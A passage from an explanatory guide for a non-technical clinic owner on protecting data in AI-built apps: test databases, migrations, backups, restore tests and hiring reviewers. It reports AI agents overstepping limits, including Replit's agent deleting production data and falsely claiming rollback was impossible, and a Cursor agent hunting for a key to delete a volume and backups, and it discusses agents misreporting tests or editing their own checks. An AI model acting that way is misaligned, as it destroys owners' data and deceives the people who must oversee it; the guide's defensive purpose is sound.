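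The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation, so it may have been guessing. Lemkin believed the agent at first and nearly lost the data as a result.

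Accounts differ on who recovered the wiped database. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". Lemkin's account is the main source for the number of warnings, the invented records and the false statement about rollback, though he published screenshots of some of the agent's messages.

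SaaStr reports that within 72 hours Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, along with better rollback and a planning mode. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the first version, in which each new app started with an empty production database and developers moved changes into it by hand.

Separating development data from production data would have confined the damage to test data, even if the agent had ignored all of Lemkin's warnings. SaaStr makes the same argument but notes that the new planning mode still wouldn't enforce a code freeze.

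### Where Replit, Lovable and Supabase keep test data

The platforms now differ considerably in what they separate and whether the owner has to ask for it.

| Setup | Separate test database? | Extra cost | What the agent can do to live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's own database | Yes, automatically from the first publish | Computing time and storage for the production database | Read an up-to-date copy, but not change the data |
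| Lovable's built-in backend, main version | No | None | Read and change it |
| Lovable's built-in backend, in a draft | Usually, once the owner creates a draft | None, apart from the usual charge for messages | Copy real records into the draft if she asks |
| Lovable with the owner's own Supabase project | No, even in a draft | Depends on how she adds a test database | Read and change it |
| Supabase branch | Yes, once someone creates the branch | Depends on the Supabase plan | Depends on which credentials it has |

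Replit has the strictest default. According to its *Development and production databases*, the agent can't modify the production database that Replit manages, and the owner has to switch on editing before she can change records there herself. Replit enforces the restriction on the agent outside the model. However, some older apps may still use one database for both development and production. The restriction also presumably doesn't cover a database from another company, which the owner can connect by storing its credentials in the project.

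Lovable has changed its approach several times. It tested separate Test and Live databases, which confused at least some users. In *Supabase dual-DB gotcha*, Jakub describes spending two hours investigating an empty production list before realising that the data was in the test database. Lovable retired the split on 23 October 2026 and moved every project on its built-in backend to a single database.

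Its replacement is the draft, a copy of the project in which the owner can try a change. In September, a draft still used the app's real data, according to Lovable's *Explore changes with drafts*. By mid-November, Lovable had given drafts on the built-in backend their own databases, filled with example data. This doesn't help a builder who keeps working in the main version, where the agent still works on live data.

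A draft can also fall back to the live database, for example when Lovable can't copy the database's structure. Lovable shows a banner above the preview when the owner is viewing example data. It warns that if her app has a database and no banner appears once the draft has finished setting up, anything she changes in the draft also changes in the live app.

Even a draft with its own database uses the app's real secret keys and connected services. If the clinic sends text reminders through another company, a reminder the owner triggers in a draft goes to a real phone. If she connected her own Stripe account with a live key, a test payment takes real money.

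If she uses her own Supabase project, Lovable's *What if I want to test changes to my database* suggests creating a second one and connecting a second Lovable project to it. If her plan includes branching, she can instead create a Supabase branch, which Supabase's *Branching* describes as a separate environment with its own credentials and, by default, none of the original's data. Creating a branch no longer requires knowledge of Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code, according to Supabase's *Introducing Branching 2.0* (2025). A branch won't protect production if the agent also has the original project's secret key.

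The clinic owner can test for a shared database without technical help. She makes a booking in the development copy, with an unusual phrase such as "green canoe" in the notes, and looks for it in the live app. If the booking appears there, both copies use the same database. If it doesn't, they probably use different ones, but the agent could still have credentials for both. She can ask the agent to list the name of every database connection stored in the project, without showing the passwords.

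### Splitting the name column

Suppose the clinic's `patients` table has a single `name` column, and the owner wants reminders to begin with "Dear Anna". The agent proposes separate columns for first and last names. It writes a migration, a saved set of commands that changes a database's structure, and sometimes its contents, so that the same change can run on another database later:

```sql
alter table patients
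  add column first_name text, add column last_name text;
update patients set
  first_name = split_part(name, ' ', 1),
  last_name = nullif(split_part(name, ' ', 2), '');
alter table patients alter column last_name set not null;
alter table patients drop column name;
```

The first command adds two empty columns. The second copies the first word of each name into one and the second word into the other. The third requires every patient to have a last name, and the fourth deletes the old column.

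The development database has ten invented patients, all with two-word names like Anna Berg, so the migration works on every record. Production has 3,000 real patients. Suppose 2,700 have two-word names, 60 have only one word on file, and 240 have three words or more.

When the migration runs on production, the third command fails because 60 patients have no last name. This is a fairly good outcome if the commands run as a single transaction, meaning all of them take effect or none do, because the database then cancels the whole change and no data is lost.

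The danger comes when the owner pastes the error into the chat, because the easiest repair is to remove the third command. The migration then succeeds. The 60 patients get a blank last name, which may be correct. But Maria del Carmen Ruiz becomes "Maria" and "del", and the last command deletes the only complete copy of her name. The same happens, without an error, to everyone else whose name has more than two words.

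A safer migration adds and fills the new columns but keeps the old one. The owner can request this in ordinary language: "Keep the old name column until I tell you to delete it." She can then check the results for a few weeks before asking for the old column to be deleted.

### How the change reaches production

The platforms carry out this last step differently. When the owner publishes on Replit, the platform compares the structure of the two databases and applies the differences to production. Publishing apparently wouldn't copy the names into the new columns, because copying them changes the data rather than the structure. Production would gain two empty columns and lose the one that holds the names. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the owner's approval, so she can stop this if she understands the warning.

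When Replit's production databases were still in beta, a user complained in the forum thread *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production* that he had found no way to convert existing records along with the database's structure. Replit now lets owners run commands on production by hand, but offers only limited support for this. The agent could instead put the conversion in the app's server code, which runs on production after publishing.

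Publishing an app on Replit copies its row-level security rules to the production database, but not its grants or database functions, so an access test that passes in development may fail in production.

Accepting a draft on Lovable immediately applies its structural changes to the live database. If the draft has its own database, one failed structural change cancels them all. If they all succeed, the published app keeps running its old code, which still looks for the `name` column, until the owner publishes again. Patients could see errors in the meantime. Lovable doesn't make a backup when the owner accepts a draft, so it recommends exporting the database first.

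When a draft shares the live database, the agent takes the extra precaution of leaving the old column in place after it adds new columns and copies the data over.

### Realistic test data without real patients

Ten tidy names were a poor test because they lacked the variety of real ones. Replit offers a publish preview, a temporary copy of the production environment with the database changes applied. The owner could look up Maria del Carmen Ruiz in the preview and see what the changes had done to her name before they affected any patient.

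Copying real patient records into development spreads private information. The agent may read the records while it works, which can send them to the company that runs the model, and everyone who helps build the app can see them. If the copy includes phone numbers and the reminder service is live, a test could text real patients.

If the owner asks for real patient records in a draft, Lovable's agent saves them in an example data file, which is part of the project's code. Once she accepts the draft, every new draft starts with those records. If she also syncs the code to GitHub, the records go there too. Lovable asks before copying personal details and advises leaving out any that the test doesn't need.

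Supabase has pointed to tools that copy production data while anonymising it. That helps with privacy, but a tool that replaces every patient's name with something like "Test Patient" also removes the unusual names that would break a migration.

For this change, the owner can manage without copying anyone. She asks for a count of how many names have one word, two words, or three or more, which reveals no names. Then she invents patients to match and writes down what she expects:

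| Name on file | First name | Last name |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | Anna | Berg |
| Mary Ann Hughes | Mary Ann | Hughes |
| Juan García López | Juan | García López |
| Suryani | Suryani | None |
| Okafor, Chidi | Chidi | Okafor |

The table shows that the problem is in the names as well as the code, because no rule that counts words can split both Mary Ann Hughes and Juan García López correctly. The clinic will have to ask some patients how to split their names, or have reception correct the doubtful ones by hand, and it needs to keep the old column until that work is finished.

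### Faulty code that the owner publishes

An agent without credentials to change or delete production data can't destroy that data directly, however badly it misunderstands an instruction. This restriction doesn't keep the data private from the agent, though. Replit's agent, for example, can read live records that it can't change.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the app. Once the owner publishes the app, the agent's code runs with the production credentials, because it has to read and change real bookings. Suppose the agent later adds a feature that merges duplicate patients when their first and last names match. The feature works on the invented patients. But in production, the faulty migration has turned both Maria del Carmen Ruiz and Maria del Mar Ortega into "Maria del", so the app combines their records. One woman's visit notes could then appear in the other's file, although the agent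 never accessed the production database.

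## Checkpoints, rollback and backups

If the duplicate-merging feature combines two patients' records, the owner needs a copy of the database from before the merge to recover the originals. Most platforms have a button that returns an app to an earlier version, but it usually restores only the code and leaves the damaged live records as they are.

### How a checkpoint works

A checkpoint is a saved state of a project that the owner can return to with a rollback. Replit's agent creates checkpoints automatically as it works. According to Neon, which provides Replit's databases, each checkpoint combines a saved version of the code, a marked point in the database's history and the agent's memory at the time.

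When the owner previews a checkpoint, Neon creates a branch, a separate version of the database as it stood at the checkpoint, without copying all the data. Replit loads the matching code and runs the app in a temporary environment, where she can try things without affecting real bookings. If she chooses "Rollback here", Replit returns the project's files, the development database and the agent's memory to that point. The agent's memory no longer includes what went wrong afterwards, so she should describe the fault if she asks for the merge feature again.

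A Replit rollback never changes the production database, so it would not restore the clinic's bookings. She could think otherwise because Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists "connected databases" among the things a checkpoint captures. According to an older version of the guide, a rollback left out even the development database unless the user asked to include it.

### What an earlier version contains

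Platforms differ in what they restore with the code, but none of the buttons in this table also restores the live data.

| Platform | What returning to an earlier version restores | Separate ways to recover live data |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Files, development database, agent's memory | Recovery to any second in the past 7 days by default; optional daily backups on Core and higher plans |
| Lovable, built-in backend | Code, including server functions | Export of the whole database; backups unclear |
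| Bolt | Project files | Export of rows; no backup control in the database menu |
| Base44 | Code and design | Backups for 7 days on the Elite plan, 30 on Business and Enterprise |
| Netlify | The published site | A backup from each publish, which the owner restores separately |

Lovable's guides leave it unclear whether an owner can restore a backup of her database. The overview of the built-in backend lists restoring backups among the functions of the Database view, but gives no backup schedule or retention period. The guide to the Database view describes exports but no restore function, and warns that deleting a row there is permanent. Until the owner has found a restore button and used it, her own exports are the only backup she can rely on.

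The database's structure can also stop matching the code. If the agent has deleted the old `name` column and the owner reverts the code, the restored code will look for a column that no longer exists. Lovable makes this less likely, because its agent refuses by default to delete or rename columns. Hercules, another app builder, saves the database's structure and the app's settings in each version, but not the records or uploaded files.

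Uploaded files often need their own backup. A Supabase database backup contains only a list of the files, so if someone deletes a patient's referral letter, restoring the database can bring back the entry for the letter but not the letter itself. Tools also differ in how a rollback affects the conversation with the AI. Lovable keeps the whole chat, whereas Replit returns the agent's memory to the earlier point.

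### Snapshots and point-in-time recovery

Version history mainly records changes to the app. A database snapshot copies all the records as they are at one moment, and is usually taken once a day. According to Supabase's *Database Backups*, customers can go back 7 days on the Pro plan, 14 on Team and up to 30 on Enterprise. If the snapshot ran at midnight and a fault occurred at 17:00, restoring the snapshot would also erase the bookings made that day before the fault.

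Point-in-time recovery fills this gap with a log of every change to the database. To return to 16:59, Supabase loads the last snapshot before that time and replays the logged changes up to 16:59. It normally saves the log every two minutes, so at worst the owner loses about two minutes of bookings. On Supabase this is a paid add-on that replaces the daily backups. Replit turns on point-in-time recovery automatically for production databases, but the owner can shorten the recovery window to six hours or turn the feature off.

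Snapshots and logs are often in the same account as the database, where one action can remove them all. Supabase deletes a project's backups when someone deletes the project. The app-building platform Bubble has a control, described in its *Delete all database change history*, that permanently removes every backup. An independent backup is a copy kept in a different place, under a login that neither the app nor the agent has.

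### How six days cost 240 bookings

Suppose the clinic publishes a new rescheduling page with a fault. Whenever a patient moves an appointment, the app also overwrites someone else's. Nobody notices for six days, until two patients arrive for the same slot. During that time, patients make 40 new bookings a day.

The owner can restore the database to the minute before the faulty page went live. That brings back the overwritten appointments, but it removes every booking since:

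40 bookings a day × 6 days = 240 bookings

Noticing the fault sooner would save far more bookings than restoring faster. Noticing it after one day instead of six would save 200. Cutting the restore from two hours to ten minutes would let patients make only about three more, if bookings arrive evenly around the clock. The type of backup also matters less than noticing the fault early, since a daily snapshot would lose at most about 40 more bookings than point-in-time recovery.

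The delay in noticing a fault also determines whether a good copy still exists. If backups are kept for seven days, the owner has one day left. Had she noticed on the eighth day, no copy from before the fault would have been left. Having a receptionist compare a few of each day's appointments with the confirmations patients received may therefore save more data than a better backup plan.

Some of the 240 bookings may be for patients who created their accounts that week. Bubble's *Database Copy & Backups* describes restoring as dangerous because going back a week removes the accounts of everyone who has signed up since.

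She can keep the later bookings if someone merges them with the old copy. She should first take the booking page offline and export the current appointments. The safest next step is to restore the old copy beside the live database and leave the current version unchanged, as Databricks does by default for its hosted databases. Replit's point-in-time restore replaces the live data, and she can then restore to earlier points but not later ones, so the export has to come first.

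The agent or a helper can then take the overwritten appointments from the old copy and the 240 new ones from the export. If a patient really did move her appointment that week, though, the old copy has the wrong time. If the fault made Tuesday at 15:00 look free and someone else booked it, two patients have a good claim to the slot. Software can list these conflicts, but reception will have to phone the patients to settle them.

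Replit advises restoring the database first, then rolling back the code and publishing again, so that data and code return to the same moment. Until the rolled-back code is published, the faulty page could damage the restored appointments, which is another reason to take the page offline.

### What a restore cannot undo

Restoring a clinic's database changes only the clinic's own records. If its app has texted 50 patients the wrong appointment time, those texts are still on their phones. The restored database may also have no record of those texts, so the app could send some reminders twice.

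If patients prepaid for 100 of the 240 later bookings, the restore removes those bookings but leaves the money with the payment company. The owner can use the company's list of payments to work out who paid, then rebuild their bookings or issue refunds.

Restoring a backup won't retrieve patient records that strangers have already copied, and it might reopen the leak. The row rules are part of the database, so an old copy can bring back the rule that let strangers in. After any restore, the owner should log in as Ben again and check whether Anna's booking is visible.

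### The PocketOS deletion

A Cursor agent used by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, deleted a production database and its backups. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the fullest account of how it happened.

The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. To fix this, it searched for a key that would let it delete a volume, the storage that holds a database. It found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. He concluded from the hosting company's documentation that the backups had been on the same volume and were gone too. The newest copy he could recover was three months old.

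The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old copy and began rebuilding the rest from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them.

The hosting company, Railway, confirms much of this. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the key gave access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the older route the agent used carried them out immediately. Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

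Railway recovered the data more than 30 hours after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Neither side's account makes clear which copy Railway used.

Other customers couldn't count on getting their data back. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, someone asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replied that deleting a volume this way was immediate and permanent. In another case, Claude Code erased engineer Alexey Grigorev's live site and years of course data. Fortune (2026) reports that he needed help from support staff at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to restore the data.

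Railway now delays these deletions by 48 hours, however an agent makes them, and delays the deletion of backups too. But Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The delay would have protected PocketOS, which noticed the deletion within minutes, but it would have ended long before the clinic noticed its overwritten appointments.

### Keeping a backup beyond the agent's reach

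For a backup to survive a mistake like this, no key that the agent can find should be able to delete or overwrite it. Not giving the agent such a key isn't enough, because Crane's agent went looking for one. The backup's login therefore shouldn't be in the project's secrets, the chat or any file on a computer where a coding agent runs.

The University of Cambridge uses its database provider's backups for its services and also exports the data to a separate project on a schedule. Some organisations also lock each backup for a fixed period, during which not even an administrator can delete it.

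The clinic owner can get much of this protection with a downloaded file. Lovable's *Advanced settings* describes an export of the whole database, available once a day and limited to 5 GB. Lovable saves the file in the project's own storage, and nobody can download it once the built-in backend is removed. The owner should therefore download each export promptly and keep it on an encrypted drive that she unplugs afterwards. She needs to download uploaded documents separately.

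The owner may need help restoring Lovable's export. Dreamlit (2026), which offers its own migration tool, points out that this requires command-line tools. The owner should find someone who can use them before she needs to restore anything.

### A restore test without code

The owner can find out whether a backup works by restoring it and looking for bookings she recognises:

1. On the live app, she books an appointment for an invented patient, types "yellow tent" in the notes and uploads a small document. She writes down the total number of appointments.
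2. She makes a backup, or waits for the next automatic one.
3. She makes a second invented booking, with "red bucket" in the notes.
4. She or a helper restores the backup into a separate database and connects a private copy of the app to it, with reminders and payments switched off.
5. She opens the calendar in that copy. "Yellow tent" should be there, "red bucket" should not, and the total should match her note, give or take any bookings patients made before the backup ran. She also tries to open the document.

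The "red bucket" should be missing because it was never in the backup. If it appears, she is probably looking at the live database and has learned nothing about the backup.

If the platform can only restore over the live database, she should run the test before the first real patient books, because a later test could delete bookings. The separate copy contains real patients' records, so it needs the same access rules as the live app, and she should delete it after the test.

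A successful test proves that this backup was readable and contained the bookings she checked, and that someone available to her knew how to restore it. It also shows how long a restore takes. If the document won't open, she needs to back up files separately.

A successful backup test doesn't guarantee that next month's backup will work. Replit, for example, archives a database after 24 hours without use, and scheduled backups stop while it is archived. The owner should check the date of the latest backup regularly and repeat the test every few months.

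A successful restore also doesn't show whether the agent can delete the backup. To find out, she needs a list of every account and key that can delete it. If any of those keys is stored in the project, the agent could delete the backup along with the bookings.

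## Hiring a professional to review or rescue the app

The clinic's owner needs someone who can read code to resolve some of her doubts about the app. She can test a backup herself, but she can't confirm that the agent listed every key that could delete it, or tell whether every server function checks who is asking. A professional could look into both, but judging the professional's work takes much the same knowledge as judging the code.

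### What the owner can buy

Sellers use words like "review", "audit" and "rescue" loosely, so the owner should compare what each service includes.

| Service | What the owner hands over | What she gets back | What stays unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short security review | Access to the project and a description of the app | A list of the most obvious problems | Most of the code |
| Penetration test | The app's address, test accounts and permission to attack | A report of the attacks that worked | Weaknesses that the testers didn't try, and faults unrelated to security |
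| Full code audit | All the code, and the database's structure and rules | A ranked list of problems | Whether the app follows the clinic's own rules, unless she supplies them |
| Repair | A list of problems and permission to change the app | A corrected version of the same app | Anything not on the list |
| Rewrite | Her requirements and her existing data | A new app | The new code, until someone else reviews it |
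| Continuing maintenance | Standing access to the project | Updates and repairs as problems appear | Changes she makes without telling the maintainer |

*Lovable.dev Rescue*, a redleg.dev page where a developer advertises repairs to Lovable apps, lists prices for several of these services. For $499, the developer checks an app for security and publishing problems and delivers written findings in three business days. A full audit costs $1,500, takes a week, and produces a report of every issue found and a fixed price for fixing them. Most rescues then cost $15,000 to $50,000. The page lists no separate price for a rewrite or for maintenance. These are one seller's figures, and people who contact a rescue service probably have apps in worse shape than average.

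Prices for penetration tests vary even more. *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*, by sophron, puts the typical cost from $1,000 to more than $100,000, but also describes freelancers who charge less than $100. The AI test that Lovable sold for $100 in March is at the bottom of this range.

For a rescue, redleg.dev promises to check the row-level security (RLS) of every table, move permission checks out of the browser code, replace exposed keys and set up a separate test database. The developer claims to regularly find tables where RLS is off or a rule lets everyone in. That is plausible, given how many readable databases UpGuard and others found. But the page doesn't mention that Supabase stopped exposing new tables automatically in 2026, so a newer project may be in better condition than the advertisement suggests. The listed work also doesn't include checking whether the app charges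 the right cancellation fee.

The same developer recommends repairing an app if the database's structure is mostly right, the screens work and real customers already use it. Rewriting makes more sense if months of chat edits have left a structure that nobody can explain, or if the business needs to change the core of its data. By these criteria the clinic should repair its app. A rewrite would also mean moving 3,000 patients' records into a new database, which carries the same risk of damaging them as the agent's split of the name column did.

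### Who is paying for this work

Demand seems to be growing, but most published figures measure something broader than repairs to AI-built apps. Fiverr's *Businesses Race to Hire Claude Code Specialists As Demand Surges 938%* (2026) reports that searches for vibe coding on the freelance marketplace rose 61% over six months. The 938% in the title is also a rise in searches, and someone who searches for a Claude Code specialist may want a new app built. Neither percentage shows how many people searched. Fiverr does sell repairs to customers who can't code, including bug fixing, database work and making projects ready for production.

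Another marketplace, Freelancer.com, counted 10,760 listings for correcting AI-generated work between August 2025 and June 2026, an increase of 87%, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. Graphic design was the most common category, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing, and most of the work had little to do with software. Freelancer.com's chief executive, Matt Barrie, said the work often comes from small companies and entrepreneurs who use AI for a first version and then hit problems they can't solve. Freelancers complained that these clients expect repairs to be quick and cheap, when the work can take as long as starting again.

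Reporting on software repair rests on individual cases. 404 Media's *The Software Engineers Paid to Fix Vibe Coded Messes* describes freelancers and whole companies in this business, but its reporter couldn't confirm that the self-described "vibe coding cleanup specialists" in a widely shared screenshot were earning money from the work. Hamid Siddiqi, a Fiverr seller, told 404 Media that he had 15 to 20 regular clients, according to Gizmodo's *After AI Led to Layoffs, Coders Are Being Hired*. He described his market as developers and small teams, who may be better able than the clinic owner to judge his work.

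### Why a reviewer's quality is hard to see

A security review is a credence good, a term the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973 for goods and services whose quality the buyer can't readily assess even after buying them. The owner of an app can judge a restaurant meal once she has eaten it, but a clean security report could mean that her app is safe or that the reviewer barely looked, and the app will work equally well either way. If strangers copy her records next year, she may never find out, or never learn whether the fault was already there during the review.

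Another economist, George Akerlof, explained in a 1970 paper on used cars what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose a careful review is worth $1,500 to the clinic and takes $1,000 of the reviewer's time. A careless one, in which somebody runs a free scanner and reformats the results, costs $100 to produce and is worth nothing. If half of all reviewers are careless and the owner can't tell which, the average review is worth:

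0.5 × $1,500 + 0.5 × $0 = $750

She would be foolish to pay more than that, but at $750 the careful reviewers lose money. Some of them leave, which lowers the average quality of reviews and then the price, and the cycle repeats until only careless reviewers remain. The numbers are invented, and real markets rarely collapse this completely, because some buyers can judge the work and good reviewers build reputations. Still, an owner can't count on competition to weed out bad reviewers, for the same reason.

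Customer ratings don't help much either. Some of the cheap penetration testers had thousands of positive reviews, sophron notes, but most buyers can rate only what they can see, such as speed and politeness. The number of bids can also be overwhelming. Projects on Freelancer.com attract an average of 54, according to Search Engine Journal, which cites the company's 2025 annual report.

A firm that both diagnoses and repairs an app has a reason to exaggerate the damage, since each extra problem can become paid work. It could also recommend a rewrite when a few access rules would be enough. As with car repair, this risk exists even if most firms are honest, because the owner can't tell which ones are.

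Some pricing discourages owners from switching developers after an audit. For example, redleg.dev credits each fee towards the next step, so an owner who takes her $1,500 audit report to another developer loses that credit. The lost $1,500 is 10% of a $15,000 repair and 3% of a $50,000 one, which seems a reasonable price for a second opinion.

Hiring one firm to both review and repair the app saves the owner from paying someone else to learn an app the reviewer already understands. But for a long or expensive list of repairs, I expect an independent opinion to be worth more than the time saved.

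### How hired developers did in experiments

Experience is a poor guide to a reviewer's skill. For the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, researchers hired 30 people to review the security of a content management system, which is software for adding and editing a website's pages. Nobody found all seven of its known vulnerabilities. The reviewers did poorly overall, but their results varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the length of a report is not a good measure of its accuracy.

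In another part of the dissertation, a comparison of nine programs built to the same specification showed that reading the code and attacking the running app were complementary. An owner who can afford two checks may therefore get more from one of each than from two code reviews.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested what freelancers build when a client doesn't mention security. Posing as a start-up that had lost its developer, they hired 43 freelancers through Freelancer.com to write the registration code for a photo-sharing site. They asked roughly half to store users' passwords securely and said nothing about security to the rest. They offered €100 to some freelancers and €200 to others.

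The safe way to store a password is hashing, which turns it into a value that a program can use to check a login but can't easily turn back into the password. The researchers counted any hashing as secure, including MD5, an outdated method that attackers can crack quickly. They left out one freelancer who had guessed the job was a study.

| What the client asked for | Freelancers | Secure first version |
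|---|---|---|
| Secure password storage | 21 | 13 (62%) |
| No mention of security | 21 | 4 (19%) |

Of the 22 freelancers offered €200, 11 sent a secure first version, compared with 6 of the 20 offered €100. Higher pay may have helped, but the groups were small and the difference could easily be due to chance. More years of programming in Java, the language used for the job, didn't lead to better security.

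When a first version stored passwords as readable text, the researchers asked the freelancer to fix it. They would accept anything that looked scrambled, as a client with no knowledge of security might. Of the 18 freelancers asked, 12 added some kind of hashing, usually within hours. The other six chose methods the researchers rated insecure. Three of these used Base64, which only rewrites text in different characters, so anyone can reverse it. One of them assured the client that it was "very tough to decrypt". A clinic owner looking at the database would have seen a meaningless string and assumed the problem was solved.

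The freelancers' own accounts were also unreliable. Thirty said they would store passwords securely without being told to, but 14 of them had sent an insecure first version. Asking candidates whether they take security seriously is therefore unlikely to show which ones will write secure code.

The security company Tripwire had worse results when it commissioned 17 websites from freelancers, with bids of up to $250, and bought the 10 that they completed. According to Help Net Security's *Websites built by freelance developers are plagued with security failures*, all 10 had critical faults, and none protected its documents from unauthorised users. At the clinic, that fault would let strangers read referral letters. Tripwire sells security products and its sample was tiny, so the result shows what can happen on a cheap job, not what freelancers do in general.

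The Berkeley and password experiments predate current AI tools, which a reviewer today would probably use. The trial by Deng and colleagues suggests that AI-assisted review can work well, but it combined four audits with attempts to exploit each flaw. A freelancer could instead run one AI review and forward the output. To guard against this, the owner can run Lovable's free Deep scan first, give the reviewer the results, and ask them to confirm or reject each finding and then look for what the scan missed.

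### Putting the request in writing

The password experiment suggests that a client should state what she wants to protect. The clinic owner can do this in ordinary language, because she has already written down her access rules and fee cases. Her instructions to a reviewer might be:

1. Review the version published on 12 October, using the private copy with invented patients.
2. List every table, server function and database function, and mark the ones you checked.
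3. Try to get around each limit in the attached access table, with direct requests as well as through the screens.
4. Look for any way to mark a booking as paid without paying, or to cancel late without the fee.
5. For each problem, write steps that I can follow to see it happen, or explain why that isn't possible.
6. List what you didn't examine.
7. Test the repairs within 30 days, at a price we agree now.

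The second instruction lets the owner see what the review didn't cover, such as older functions that the reviewer never opened. The last instruction matters because, without a retest, the owner has only the repairer's word that the problems are fixed.

She should ask for a price for the review alone and tell the reviewer that someone else will do the repairs. That removes most of the reviewer's reason to exaggerate the problems. A reviewer on a flat fee might still stop early, but the lists of what was and wasn't checked make this easier to notice.

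### Seeing each problem on the running app

The fifth instruction turns most technical findings into something the owner can judge:

| Finding | What she should see before the repair | What she should see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients can read each other's bookings | Anna's "purple kayak" note in a reply to a request from Ben's account | A refusal or an empty answer for Ben, while Anna can still read her note |
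| Anyone can mark a booking as paid | An unpaid test booking changes to "paid", with no payment on the payment company's list | The booking stays unpaid until a payment arrives |
| Patients can avoid the late fee | A patient moves an appointment to next week, cancels it and pays nothing | The app charges the fee or refuses the change |

This keeps her from paying to fix problems that don't exist. It also helps her decide what is urgent, because she can judge the harm of a leaked note more easily than she can interpret a "high" severity label.

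Some real problems are hard or unsafe to demonstrate. An expert might need days to exploit a known vulnerability in a ready-made package, and testing whether the agent can delete a backup could destroy the backup. For the package, the reviewer can point to the vulnerability's entry in the public CVE list and explain whether the app uses the affected part. For the backup, the owner can ask to see which accounts have permission to delete it. If the only evidence for an expensive repair is the reviewer's opinion, the owner should get a second opinion before paying.

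Demonstrations don't reveal what a reviewer missed. sophron tested cheap penetration testers with a login form containing two planted flaws, both of which needed manual analysis to find. The owner can test a reviewer the same way, using the planted fault she used to try out the Deep scan. A reviewer who misses it hasn't carried out the third instruction.

### What a second reviewer adds

Retesting the serious findings after the repair is the cheaper of two jobs a second reviewer can do. The second reviewer repeats the first reviewer's steps and tries small variations. For example, if the repair stops Ben from reading Anna's booking, the second reviewer can check whether he can still change it or open her documents. The second reviewer should have no share in the repair fee.

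The more expensive job is a fresh review from the same instructions, without seeing the first report. Comparing the two reports then gives a rough estimate of how many faults both people missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 8 real faults and the second finds 6, with 4 in common. The second found half of the first reviewer's faults, so perhaps that person finds about half of all faults. If 6 is half, the total is 12:

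8 × 6 / 4 = 12

Together the two reviewers found 10 different faults (8 + 6 − 4), which leaves about two still to be found. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and it is probably too low because two reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Still, the owner can do the calculation without reading code, once a reviewer has marked which findings describe the same fault. If the two reports had only one finding in common, the estimated total would rise to 48, and she should be very reluctant to launch.

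Two full reviews may cost too much for a small clinic. A sensible compromise is to pay for one independent audit, let the coding agent attempt the simple repairs in the private copy, and pay the auditor to retest them. Harder repairs, such as moving payment checks from the browser to the server, may still need a developer.

### What access to give

A reviewer can do most of the work on a copy of the app that uses invented patient records instead of the clinic's real ones. The owner should create a separate account for the reviewer and remove it when the job ends, because a shared password would still work afterwards.

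A developer who repairs the app needs more access than one who only reviews it, and could leave a way back in, by accident or on purpose. Tripwire checked the websites it bought for such ways in, including hidden entrances and passwords written into the code. After a repair, the owner should remove the developer's access, replace any secret keys the developer could see, and ask the second reviewer to look for new administrator accounts. She should also keep the hosting account, web address and code in the clinic's name, so that she can change developers without asking the old one.

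### Why a review goes out of date

A review covers one version of the app. If the owner asks the agent to add a waiting list the next day, it may create a table without access rules or change a function the reviewer had approved. redleg.dev warns that even a small change by prompt can silently reopen a security hole.

The risk adds up quickly. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking an access rule. After 50 changes, the chance that at least one has done so is:

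1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

The 1% figure is invented, and a new button colour is much less risky than a new kind of login. But a builder who makes ten changes a week would reach 50 changes in five weeks. Newly reported vulnerabilities in the app's packages can also make a review out of date.

The owner can get more from a paid review by finishing the planned features first, so that the reviewer examines a version she doesn't intend to change much. She should save that version as a checkpoint and note its date in the report. A later reviewer can then compare the current code and database rules with the checkpoint and examine only the differences, which should cost less than starting again.

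In the meantime, she can repeat the reviewer's demonstrations herself after each change that affects logins, payments or the database. A developer can also turn them into automated tests that send requests directly to the database as Anna and as Ben. redleg.dev includes such tests in its repairs. The coding agent can edit these tests, so the owner should keep the reviewer's original steps somewhere the agent can't reach.

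## Which safeguards depend on the model being honest

The clinic owner can hire a reviewer now and then, but she relies on the coding agent every day. Some safeguards work only if the agent is honest about what it did. Others work even if it lies, but they fail if it misunderstood her or if nobody thought to ask for a protection.

### Three different failures

An agent misreports when it says something false about its own work or claims more than it established. Suppose the agent tells the owner it tested the reminder emails when it never ran a test. The platform's command log would show that no test ran, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong cancellation fee or an open database table.

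An agent can also be honest but wrong. The agent that misread the cancellation fee accurately reported that its tests had passed. The owner's 23-hour test case catches that mistake, but it doesn't check the reminder emails or who can read patients' records.

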